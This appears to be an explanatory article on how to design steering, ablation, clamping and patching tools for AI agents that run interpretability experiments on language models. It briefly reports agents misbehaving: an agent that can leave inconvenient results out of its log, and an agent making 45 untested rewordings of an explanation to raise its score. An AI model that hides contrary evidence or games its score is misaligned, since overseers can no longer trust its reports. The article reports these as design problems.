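# Designing steering, ablation and patching calls for automated interpretability agents

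## Language models, internal activations and agents that experiment on them

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. In early work, researchers chose the experiment and a language model only described the results, such as the kind of text that activates a given neuron. In newer systems, the language model also chooses the experiments. It forms a hypothesis about part of another model, requests a change to that part's activations, reads the results and revises the hypothesis.

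The agent is the model that chooses the experiments, and the target model is the model it studies. An intervention call is a request to change the target model's internals and report the effect. Designing this call means deciding what the agent may specify, what the software computes and what text it returns. Those decisions depend on what can be changed inside a language model.

### One forward pass

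Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital city of Italy is", a good model puts much of the probability on "Rome". To produce longer text, a program samples a token, which means picking one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Each run from prompt to probabilities is called a forward pass.

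Most large language models are transformers. In its forward pass, a transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is easy to analyze, has 12 layers.

An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and adds the results in proportion to the weights. Researchers say a head "attends to" a word when it gives that word's position a large weight. Different sets of learned numbers determine where a head attends and what it copies, so an experimenter can study the two separately.

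The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward layer) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are the neurons.

Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they start from. They add to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer's work at one position as two additions:

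$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h, \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer and $x^{\text{new}}$ is the vector that leaves it. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each component only adds to it, so the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. It therefore makes sense to work out the contribution of a single head.

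At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix and gets one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only differences between logits matter. If the logit of "Rome" is 2 higher than that of "Paris", then "Rome" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other tokens score.

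Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model also predicts the next token from this position, which in the Italy prompt is the position of "is". Any information about Italy has to reach that position before it can affect the answer.

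An activation is the vector that one component produces at one token position. Even a small model produces many of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so on the six-token Italy prompt the heads alone produce 864 activations.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation often have no clear meaning, so many researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to represent one concept. An activation can contain several features in different amounts, and their directions can overlap.

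The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critical discussion of the method, describes its two steps. The SAE first maps an activation to a much longer list of numbers, of which only a few are active for any one input. It then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots + h_n d_n$$

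Each $d_i$ is a candidate feature direction, and $h_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. The error term is whatever the sum does not reproduce. A researcher, or another language model, then guesses a label for each feature, such as "names of countries", from the texts on which it is active. Some SAE features correspond to nothing a person can interpret, as Barez notes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda for agents that diagnose and correct models.

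Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs, which makes them an alternative to SAE features. This choice matters in practice when designing an intervention call, because the agent has to name what it wants to change, which could be a head, a neuron or an SAE feature.

### Four ways to change an activation

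Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation, usually to push the model's output towards a concept. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or feature by setting it to zero or to an average value. Clamping holds a feature at a fixed level whatever the input, as Anthropic did in 2024 with "Golden Gate Claude". Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with the same component's activation on another.

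A full patching sweep needs a forward pass for every component, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and that number is multiplied by the number of prompts, positions and alternative values tested. This takes so much compute that someone has to choose which experiments are worth running, and researchers have begun to let agents make that choice.

### Agents and tool calls

An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over several turns, choosing each step based on the results so far. It acts through tool calls, which are pieces of text in an agreed format that name a function and supply its arguments. A separate program reads each call, runs the function and adds the output to the agent's context as text, so the agent never handles the target model's activations directly.

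Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Its job was to explain what individual heads and MLPs do when a model performs a simple task. It had four tools:

- activation patching;
- the logit lens, which puts an intermediate vector through the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it favours;
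- a tool that reports where a head attends;
- a tool that lists the tokens of a prompt with their position numbers.

In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and proposed experiments to distinguish between them, stating the purpose of each experiment. On average, it used 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds to explain one component. MAIA, an earlier agent for vision models, follows the same pattern, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*.

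### One cycle of an experiment

Suppose an agent has to find out whether attention head 8 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, carries the country's identity in "The capital city of Italy is". Its first hypothesis is that this head copies information about "Italy" to the position of "is".

To test it, the agent makes a patching call. It supplies the Italy prompt, a counterfactual prompt ("The capital city of Germany is"), the position of "is" in each, the layer and head, and two tokens to watch, "Rome" and "Berlin". The program runs the Germany prompt and stores the head's output at "is". Then it runs the Italy prompt, replaces the head's output with the stored vector, and finishes the forward pass. It returns the change in probability for each of the two tokens.

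Suppose "Rome" becomes less probable and "Berlin" more probable. The head's output evidently depends on the country, and the target model uses that output. But the result would be the same whether the head passes on the country's name or has already retrieved the capital. To find out which, the agent can apply the logit lens to the head's output on the Italy prompt and see whether "Italy" or "Rome" scores higher.

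This head is real, and human researchers have studied it. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) ran GPT-2 small on 225 prompts about capitals, made from 15 templates and 15 countries. Head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 did most to promote the right answer through their direct effect on the final residual stream. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more their output points towards the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. But when Lv and colleagues decoded what head 8 in layer 9 copies from the country's position, correct capitals were among the top five tokens, so the head also does part of the lookup. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) put more weight on the lookup. In their account,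 such heads attend from the last position to the country and extract the capital.

A result of no change would be harder to interpret. In the instructions for their patching tool, Haklay and colleagues tell the agent that it could mean either that the head has no influence on the token or that the two prompts produce activations with the same relevant information. The findings of Lv and colleagues suggest a third explanation, which is that head 0 in layer 10 may also pass the country along. Patching one head would then leave the other still passing along Italy, and the effect could be small even though the hypothesis is right.

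In a run from which Haklay and colleagues publish one round and the final conclusion, an agent may have concluded too much from a failed patch. The agent was studying head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". It saw that the head attended strongly to the recipient's name, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87 in three examples, and that the head's output favoured that name. It proposed five explanations and tested them with new verbs, reversed names and patching. Disabling the head lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, but patching did not carry specific names from one prompt to another. The agent concluded that the head encodes position or structure rather than identity. Human researchers had described this head as one of three that copy the name itself. With the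 other two still copying the original name, the failed transfer is weak evidence that this head carries no identity.

### What the call exposes and what it returns

The agent can vary only what the tool's arguments expose. In the patching tool of Haklay and colleagues, the arguments are the two sets of prompts, the positions, the layers and heads, and optionally the tokens to watch. These are enough for the Italy experiment and for some finer ones. Haklay and colleagues give an example that puts a solved case before the question: "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is". They tell the agent to patch in an activation from a prompt about Austria. If "Vienna" becomes more probable, the activation stored the identity of a country, and if "Paris" does, it stored a position in the prompt's pattern. The agent cannot replace the head's output with its average over many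 countries, which is how Lv and colleagues erased the country's identity in their experiments, because the tool has no argument for that.

The returned text limits the agent just as much. If the agent names no tokens to watch, the same tool reports on only the ten most probable ones. "Berlin" could become many times more probable after a patch and still not make the list, so the agent would have no sign of the increase.

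Haklay and colleagues also measured how much their agent relies on tool results by mixing scrambled values into them. The agent's explanations became much less accurate once the scrambled share passed 70 percent. Smaller amounts of noise made little difference, perhaps because the agent could still see the pattern or already knew the answer. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.1 could list from memory the heads in the circuit under study and their published roles. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the agent's calls were informative.

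Removing part of the output altogether gives a cleaner test. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports such a test on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an unusual trait for others to find. An investigator model received both steered and unsteered text from the target in one condition, and only the unsteered text in another. The comparison confirmed that the investigator's results came from the steering for all but one of the trained models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) start their agent off with one steered and one unsteered text for every steering prompt, so it can see what steering changed.

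More tool output does not always help an agent, though. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), agents used tools that describe a target model's activations without changing them. The standard setting allowed five calls per claim and, for two of the three tools, 32 token positions per call. Allowing ten calls or 64 positions gave the agents no advantage, and neither did any other setting tried.

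## Fixed functions or free code: how the agent requests an intervention

In the Italy example, the agent only fills in the arguments of a patching tool. The tool is a typed function, so its name, arguments and output format are fixed. Designers can instead give the agent a small library of functions and let it write programs that call them, or let it write arbitrary code that accesses the target model's internals. The choice affects which experiments the agent can run, which errors it can make without detecting them, what a run costs and how easily a person can check the work.

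### MAIA: programs built from fixed functions

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (2024), studies vision models. It runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images as well as text. Its usual task is to describe what makes one unit of a vision model, such as a neuron, respond. The system prompt documents two Python classes, `System` and `Tools`, and for each experiment MAIA writes a short program that uses them.

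The `System` class holds the model under study. MAIA names a unit by its number, layer and model, for instance unit 122 in layer 4 of ResNet-152, an image classifier. It then passes a list of images to `system.neuron`. For each image, this function returns the unit's highest activation and a masked copy of the image, in which everything is darkened except the region the unit responded to.

The `Tools` class supplies the images. `dataset_exemplars` searches a large photograph collection for the 15 images that activate the unit most, and MAIA often starts with it. `text2image` generates images from descriptions that MAIA writes, and `edit_images` changes an image according to an instruction. In a typical test, MAIA generates a dog standing on grass, uses `edit_images` to replace the dog with a lion, and compares the unit's activation on the two pictures.

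The MAIA paper accurately describes such tests as causal interventions, but the agent intervenes on the input image and only measures the unit's activation. Neither class has a function that sets an activation to zero or replaces it, so MAIA makes no calls that intervene on activations. It can find out what makes a unit respond but not how the unit affects the model's output. For example, a neuron that responds to dogs might have no influence on whether the classifier answers "dog".

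In one application, MAIA's developers used its findings to change a model. They started with a classifier for four dog breeds, trained on computer-generated images in which each breed tended to appear against a particular kind of background. They picked 50 informative neurons from its final layer, and MAIA tested whether each one responded to a breed regardless of background, then selected 22. The developers removed the other neurons themselves and trained a new final classifier on those 22. On test images that paired the breeds with different backgrounds, the new classifier was 83.7 percent accurate, compared with 73.1 percent for the original model and 70.5 percent for one using 22 neurons picked at random.

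Any agent that runs experiments may interpret the results to fit its expectations, and two of MAIA's tools address this problem. `describe_images` and `summarize_images` send images to a new instance of GPT-4V that is not given the earlier experiments or current hypotheses. MAIA tended to use them when a hypothesis had failed or the images were complicated. Steering experiments could similarly have a fresh model describe the steered text without being told which concept the agent was testing.

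MAIA also keeps an experiment log, using `log_experiment` to record the activations and images it chooses. Later experiments cannot use anything it leaves out. The developers suggest logging data that clearly supports or refutes a hypothesis, but MAIA can still omit inconvenient results.

MAIA's developers tested which tools mattered by removing some. One version had only the dataset images, and another had only the ability to generate images. Descriptions from both versions were on average worse at predicting a unit's behaviour than those from the full system. The developers also replaced the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the stronger DALL-E 3, and the results improved with the same agent. The quality of the operation behind a call can evidently limit an agent's performance. The image-editing model is also bad at removing things, so MAIA's instructions tell the agent to ask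 for one thing to be replaced with another.

### SAIA and AnyBottle: looser for a large model, tighter for a small one

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adapted MAIA's interface for SAIA, an agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA looks for things a vision model relies on besides the object it is meant to recognise. For example, it found that one well-known image model recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them.

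MAIA had to put all the code for an experiment inside one function. SAIA writes ordinary blocks of code and can reuse variables from earlier blocks, so it can generate ten images in one experiment and edit them in the next. SAIA also has a single `display` function for text and images, whereas each of MAIA's tools had its own output format. SAIA sees only what it chooses to display, which keeps clutter out of its context but can also leave out useful information. One example in SAIA's documentation generates five images from the same description and displays only the first, with the average score for all five. An agent that follows this example couldn't tell if four scores were high and one was close to zero.

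Li and colleagues tested both agents on five artificial classifiers that rely on two attributes at once, such as a bus detector that gives higher scores to red buses in a city. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five, and MAIA in none. Unlike MAIA, SAIA also checks each conclusion on newly generated images and starts again if the conclusion predicts the scores badly, so the difference in results should not be credited to the freer code.

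*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds image classifiers that base each decision on a small set of SAE features. To name every feature, it uses an open-source version of MAIA with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on the team's own hardware, and a context of only 32,000 tokens. The shortened instructions list five calls, which fetch the top images, generate images, edit images, measure the feature and display results. Under these instructions, the agent must never create or replace the `system` and `tools` objects, which already exist when it starts, and should keep experiments small, with one to three prompts or edits per block of code.

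The outputs are smaller too. The top images would not fit in the context, so the agent gets a written summary of them. An extra function returns a small grid of numbers from 0 to 100 showing where in an image the feature responds, along with the location of the peak. The instructions also warn more than once that the dogs and grass in the documentation's examples are not evidence about the current feature, presumably because a small model can mistake them for evidence.

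The agent is asked to follow all these restrictions, but the interface does not enforce them. Because the agent still writes Python, it could replace `system` or generate fifty images in one block. A typed function can enforce the same limit by rejecting any call with more than three prompts and returning an error that explains why.

### nnsight: reading and writing activations in code

An agent that writes its own code to change activations needs access to the forward pass. In PyTorch, the library researchers use to build most neural networks, the standard way to get it is a hook, a function that PyTorch runs whenever data reaches a chosen part of the model. The experimenter writes the function, attaches it, runs the model and then detaches the function.

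NDIF's *nnsight* is a Python library that replaces hooks with ordinary reads and writes of a model's activations. The current version, 0.8.4, came out in November 2026. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains the original design with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's language model. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the code sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last position, and the model continues with "lie". The intervention takes three lines with nnsight, compared with six using a hook.

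1. The code opens a tracing context, an indented block that begins with `with lm.trace(prompt)`. Inside the block, every part of the model has an `.input` and an `.output` that the code can read or assign to.
2. The model has not run yet, so these values do not exist. nnsight records each line as an operation in an intervention graph, which is a map of operations and the values that pass between them. A read creates a "getter", a link that brings a value out of the model's computation. A write creates a "setter", a link that sends a value back in.
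3. When the block ends, nnsight joins this graph to the model's own and runs the forward pass. In the Llama experiment, the pass reaches layer 16, the three neurons get the value 10, and the remaining layers compute from there.
4. Afterwards, only the values that the code marked with `.save()` are available. Here that is the model's output, from which the code reads the predicted word.

The definition behind this is short. The model's computation is a graph $C = (V, A, E)$, in which $V$ contains values, $A$ contains operations and $E$ contains the links between them. An intervention has its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$, and two sets of links attach it to the model:

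$$G \subseteq V \times A', \qquad S \subseteq V' \times A$$

$G$ contains the getters, which run from the model's values to the experimenter's operations. $S$ contains the setters, which run from the experimenter's values to the model's operations. The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment therefore cannot read layer 20 and use the result to change layer 5 in the same forward pass, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. It has to save the value and run the model again.

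Because the graph is separate from the model, it can run on another computer. If the code adds `remote=True`, nnsight sends the experiment to NDIF, a service that keeps large open models loaded for many researchers to share, and NDIF returns the saved values. Otherwise the experiment runs on the user's own machine. Running remotely matters most for very large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory.

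According to NDIF, the current version of nnsight interleaves the code in the block with the forward pass. When the code reads a layer's output, it gets the real value as soon as the model reaches that layer, and the rest of the computation uses anything the code assigns there. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* therefore tells users to access layers in the order the model runs them, so code that accesses layer 2 and then layer 1 is wrong.

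Changes like this are a particular problem for agents, which may have learned nnsight from older examples. For instance, the 2024 code loads its model with `LanguageModel`, while the current introduction uses `TransformersModel`. NDIF publishes up-to-date material for agents as installable "skills" for the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, through a connection to the documentation service Context7, and in two files to place directly in an agent's context. One file, `CLAUDE.md`, points the agent to instructions for each kind of task, and the other explains how the library works internally.

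### An example, and what it really computes

The code below follows the current documentation. It runs GPT-2 small on the Italy prompt twice, once unchanged and once with the output of layer 9 set to zero.

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

# Load the target model
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
prompt = "The capital city of Italy is"

# First forward pass: change nothing, keep the next-token logits
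with model.trace(prompt):
    clean = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()

# Second forward pass: overwrite the output of layer 9 with zeros
with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[9].output[:] = 0
    changed = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()

# Compare the most probable next token in the two passes
print(model.tokenizer.decode(clean.argmax()))
print(model.tokenizer.decode(changed.argmax()))
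```

In this code, `h[9]` is layer 9, counting from zero, and `[:]` means "every number in it". The indices `[0, -1]` select the last position of the first prompt. Without `.save()`, neither set of logits would be available after its block ends.

The code does set layer 9's output to zero, but an agent would learn almost nothing about the layer from it. A layer's output is the whole residual stream at that point, so setting it to zero also erases the token vectors and the work of layers 0 to 8. Every position then holds the same vector of zeros, so the last two layers compute the same prediction for every prompt. To remove only the MLP's contribution in layer 9, an agent should write `model.transformer.h[9].mlp.output[:] = 0`. The two versions differ by four characters, and both run without an error and return logits of the same shape.

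### The case for a notebook

*You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that agents do better research when they can write code in a notebook. Goodfire's agent, Scribe, works in a Jupyter notebook, a document made of code cells with each cell's output underneath. The agent sends a cell through a tool call, and the notebook software runs it and returns any text, images or error messages.

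The main advantage of the notebook is that the target model and all other variables stay in memory for the rest of the session, so the agent loads the model only once. Most agents instead write a script and run it from the beginning. If the script spends several minutes loading a model and then fails on a trivial mistake, the agent has to fix the file and wait for the model to load again. In a notebook, it fixes and reruns only the cell that failed.

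Goodfire also found that notebooks keep projects tidier. Agents that work with scripts tend to create new files instead of editing old ones, so a project fills up with loose image files and near-copies of scripts, such as `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`. A notebook holds the code, the results and the agent's notes in one document. Scribe gives each notebook a timestamp and a descriptive title, so people can find an old experiment and review it as a unit.

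Goodfire bases this on several months of its own use and gives no measurements. It is clear from how notebooks work that they save loading time compared with scripts, because they keep the target model in memory between calls. The software behind typed functions can do the same.

Any design that lets an agent run its own code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks the code can reach.

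### The case for typed functions

Parkhamchuk and Payne considered a notebook for their agent and decided against it. The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and explains SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They started by checking 50 explanations from Delphi, a program that shows a language model texts on which a feature is active and asks it to identify the pattern. They judged 19 inadequate and sorted the failures into types. Seven explanations, for example, described the texts that activate a feature when the feature was about which word the model would produce next.

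They then built tools for each type of failure. `latent_info` gives the agent the tokens a feature makes more likely. `steer_generation` strengthens or weakens the feature while the target model writes, so the agent can see the effect. `verify_hypothesis`, which they found the most useful, tests new texts written to match an explanation, to fall just outside it or to break it. In one case, the agent suspected a feature stood for the word "video". It tried sentences about music videos, which left the feature inactive, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

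Parkhamchuk and Payne give three reasons for not using a notebook. Code would cost more and take longer, the record of a run would be harder to read and debug, and none of the failures they had found needed arbitrary computation to fix. They paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature with typed functions. They did not build the notebook version, so the higher cost is a prediction.

The evidence for each design thus comes from one team's experience with one kind of work. A proper test would have the same agent answer the same questions about the same target model through both interfaces. Without such a test, the best way to compare the designs is to look at where their strengths come from.

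### Flexibility

Code can express far more experiments than fixed functions can. In one of Goodfire's examples, Scribe steered an image generator by computing the difference between the model's activations for smiling and frowning faces and adding this difference while the model produced new pictures. In another, it searched for the neurons GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi and examined how much of that information the model stores more than once. A designer would have had to foresee these experiments to provide typed functions for them. The patching tool of Haklay and colleagues cannot replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, but an agent with nnsight could do so in a few lines of code.

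Parkhamchuk and Payne's answer works well for their own case. They ask the same question about every feature and had already found out by hand what usually goes wrong, so they knew which experiments the agent would need. A researcher who sends an agent to find out why a model behaves strangely doesn't know this in advance.

Typed functions can also make difficult decisions for the agent. For example, `steer_generation` searches for a suitable steering strength, while an agent working in a notebook would have to write that search itself or guess a strength.

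### Errors that produce no error message

Some mistakes in free code stop the program, and these are easy to fix in a notebook. Others let the program finish and return a plausible but wrong number, as in the example that erased the residual stream.

Indexing is another likely source of such mistakes. In GPT-2, a layer outputs a single array whose three dimensions are prompt, position and vector entry. An attention component outputs a tuple whose first member is an array with those dimensions. For attention, `output[0][:, -1]` therefore selects the vector at the last position of every prompt. For a layer, `[0]` selects the first prompt, and `[:, -1]` selects the last entry of the vector at each position. An agent that meant to zero the whole vector at the last position would instead zero one of 768 entries at every position. It would probably see very little effect and could conclude that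 the layer does not matter. nnsight can check array shapes before running the model, but this would not catch the mistake because the expression is valid for both outputs.

Because a notebook keeps its state after an error, a failed run can leave a hook attached. In the hook version of the experiment in which Llama outputs "lie", the code attaches the hook, runs the model and then detaches the hook. If the run fails, the code never reaches the detach step. In a script, the crash would end the program and remove the hook, but in a notebook the hook keeps setting the three neurons to 10 in every later forward pass, including those that the agent takes for its unmodified baseline. An edit inside an nnsight trace avoids this because it applies only to that trace.

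One experiment gives some idea of how well agents notice faulty operations. Li and colleagues sabotaged SAIA's image generator by replacing half of its prompts with an empty one, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed in 80 percent of these trials, and either changed its approach or ignored the bad images. But a wrong activation is harder to spot than an unrelated picture, because it is one number among many and nothing about it looks suspicious. Goodfire found that its agents tend to mistake bugs for discoveries and accept results as implausible as 100 percent accuracy.

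With a typed function, the designer writes the intervention once and can test it on cases where the answer is known. The agent can still choose the wrong layer or position, but it cannot get the arithmetic wrong. However, a mistake in the function would affect every call, and the agent cannot read the code to find it.

### Cost

At the prices that Parkhamchuk and Payne report, explaining all of the roughly 16,000 features in their SAE, which covers one layer of a small model, would cost between about $6,000 and $27,000. Stammer and colleagues consider an agent too expensive to use on all 8,192 features in their SAE. They first select the features that a particular classifier needs and have the agent name only those. For one simple dataset, this left 34 features.

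Free code is not always more expensive, and an agent can write code throughout an investigation for a few dollars. Li and colleagues put a full ten-round run of SAIA, which writes its own code, at about $3, and most runs end after two to four rounds. That price covers one classifier and includes generating images, so it isn't comparable to the price of explaining a feature.

A typed function is more efficient for a single intervention, because the agent writes only a name and some arguments instead of a program, but code can be more efficient for a large sweep. Suppose an agent wants to disable each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn on 50 prompts. In code, this is a loop of a few lines that prints the ten heads with the largest effects. A typed function that handles one head at a time would need 144 calls, and the result of each would remain in the agent's context. The designer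 can fix this by letting the function accept a list of heads and return a ranking, but has to anticipate the need.

### Ease of review

A reviewer can read each typed call as a single line, without knowing how to program the intervention. This helped Parkhamchuk and Payne see what their agent was doing wrong. The record for one feature shows that the agent ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then made 45 attempts to reword the explanation without running any more tests, which raised its score by 2 percent. In a notebook, the same pattern would be spread over dozens of code cells.

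Some of their tools help the agent review a long run. Its final explanation tended to omit important early findings, so Parkhamchuk and Payne added `remember_insight` and `recall_insights`, which let the agent save an observation and retrieve it before writing its answer. This is similar to MAIA's log. A notebook alone does not solve the problem, because the agent can forget what a variable showed even when the variable is still in memory.

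A notebook is the more complete record because it contains the exact computation behind each result. A reviewer who suspects the indexing mistake described above can find it in the code, whereas a typed transcript shows only what the agent asked for. But someone has to read the code, and Goodfire says that human review is already the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run. It has had some success using a second model as a reviewer, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. A reviewer can also be misled if the agent ran the cells out of order, so a careful reviewer restarts the notebook and runs it from top to bottom.

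Designers can combine fixed functions with free code by putting tested intervention functions inside a notebook, much as MAIA and SAIA call ready-made image tools from code they write. The agent might call `ablate_head(prompt, layer, head)` in a loop, then compare or plot the results. A reviewer would check the function once and look closely only at cells where the agent bypassed it and changed an activation directly.

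## What steering, ablation, clamping and patching each compute

A function named `ablate_head` could replace the head's output with zeros or with the head's average output on other prompts, and the two can give different results. "Clamp" and "strength" also have several meanings, so the designer has to choose one formula and state it in the function's description.

### The formulas on a small example

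A residual-stream activation in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the direction is $v = (1, 0)$. The dot product $h \cdot v = 3$ measures how much of the activation lies along $v$. The 4 represents the rest of the activation.

The other settings are a steering strength $\alpha = 2$, a clamping target $t = 10$, an average activation $\bar{h} = (1, 1)$, and an activation $h' = (-1, 2)$ that the same component produced on another prompt.

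| Operation | Formula | Result | Question for the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | (5, 4) | How does the output change with more of this direction? |
| Zero ablation | $0$ | (0, 0) | Does the output depend on this component at all? |
| Mean ablation | $\bar{h}$ | (1, 1) | Does the output depend on how this component responds to this particular prompt? |
| Removing a direction | $h - (h \cdot v)v$ | (0, 4) | Does the model use what lies along this direction? |
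| Clamping a direction | $h + (t - h \cdot v)v$ | (10, 4) | What does the model do with this direction held at a chosen level? |
| Patching | $h'$ | (−1, 2) | Does this component carry a difference between two prompts that matters to the output? |

Zero and mean ablation differ most when a component's output hardly varies. Suppose an attention head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers need that vector to work normally. Setting the vector to zero damages the model's output, even though the head carries no information about the prompt. Replacing it with its mean changes almost nothing. The prompts used to compute the mean also affect what the ablation removes. Replacing a component's output with its average over capital-city prompts about many countries, as Lv and colleagues did, removes information about the country but keeps whatever the prompts have in common.

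Both kinds of ablation replace the whole vector. Removing a direction subtracts only the part along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so it suits questions about one concept when a component carries several.

Steering and clamping both change only the part along $v$, but steering adds a fixed amount and clamping adds whatever is needed to reach the target. In the example, steering adds 2 and clamping adds 7. If the activation were (8, 4), both would add 2. If it were (12, 4), steering would give (14, 4), while clamping would subtract 2 and give (10, 4). A clamping call meant to strengthen a concept can therefore weaken it at positions where it was already above the target.

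The documentation for steerkit, a steering library, describes clamping as more predictable than addition because the result does not depend on the previous level. This is true of the level along $v$, but the size of the change to the activation is less predictable than with addition, because it depends on how far the activation was from the target.

The formulas for removing and clamping a direction also require $v$ to have length 1. With $v = (2, 0)$, which points the same way, $h \cdot v$ is 6 and the removal formula gives (−9, 4) instead of (0, 4). The software should therefore rescale the vector itself. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a paper on training steering vectors, writes clamping in a form that accepts any length:

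$$h + \alpha v - (h \cdot u)u, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This removes the existing component along $v$ and then adds $\alpha v$. The final component along $v$ is $\alpha$ times the length of $v$, so $\alpha = 10$ with $v = (2, 0)$ gives (20, 4). An agent that treated $\alpha$ as the target value would get twice the component it intended.

### One number, several operations

Some steering tools use the same argument for different operations. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the documentation for a website where people browse and steer SAE features, lists three methods that all take a number called "strength". Simple Additive, the default, adds that many multiples of the vector. Orthogonal Decomp multiplies the part of the activation that already lies along the vector. Projection Cap treats the number as a ceiling. Applied to $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, they give:

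| Strength | Simple Additive | Orthogonal Decomp | Projection Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (6, 4) | (2, 4) |
| 10 | (13, 4) | (30, 4) | (3, 4) |

The row for zero shows the most dangerous mistake. An agent that wants to switch a feature off may send a strength of 0. This removes the feature's direction from the activation under Orthogonal Decomp but changes nothing under Simple Additive, where the agent gets back its baseline text. It may then conclude that the feature has no influence on the output, even though it never changed the feature.

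A negative strength does not reliably switch a feature off either. Neuronpedia's instructions describe a negative strength as removing the feature, but under Simple Additive only −3 does so in this example. A strength of −2 leaves some of it, and −10 gives (−7, 4), a strong push in the opposite direction. The interface also has a setting that multiplies all strengths. One request in the documentation has a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4, so the software adds 154 times the vector, and a transcript that records only the 38.5 would mislead a reviewer.

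Goodfire's steering software, which the company deprecated in February 2026, had the same ambiguity in its `set` function, which took a `value` and a `mode`. In "nudge" mode, the default, `set` added the value to the feature's strength, and in "pin" mode it fixed the strength at that value. If an agent needed to pin a feature at 10 but left out the mode, the call would have added 10 to the feature's strength instead.

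"Clamp" can mean setting a feature to a fixed value at every position or only where the feature is already active. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko et al., 2025) proposes a table format for sharing edits to a model. Each row lists a feature, an action and a `steering_coefficient`. The "add" action multiplies the feature's vector by the coefficient and adds the result at every position. The "clamp" action sets the feature's value to the coefficient, but only at positions where the feature is already above zero.

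That condition matters because they wanted to stop Gemma 2 2B from answering questions about dangerous biology. They clamped five features for topics such as viral RNA to −300. Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 58.6 to 29.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 57.1 to 55.2 percent. With "add" and the same −300, the edit would have applied to every token of every prompt. However, a clamp that acts only on active features cannot introduce a concept into unrelated text.

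The simplest remedy is a separate function for each operation, with an argument name that fits only that operation. steerkit does this, naming the argument `target` for clamping and `gamma` for multiplying. An agent that confuses the two will then usually get an error message instead of a plausible but wrong result.

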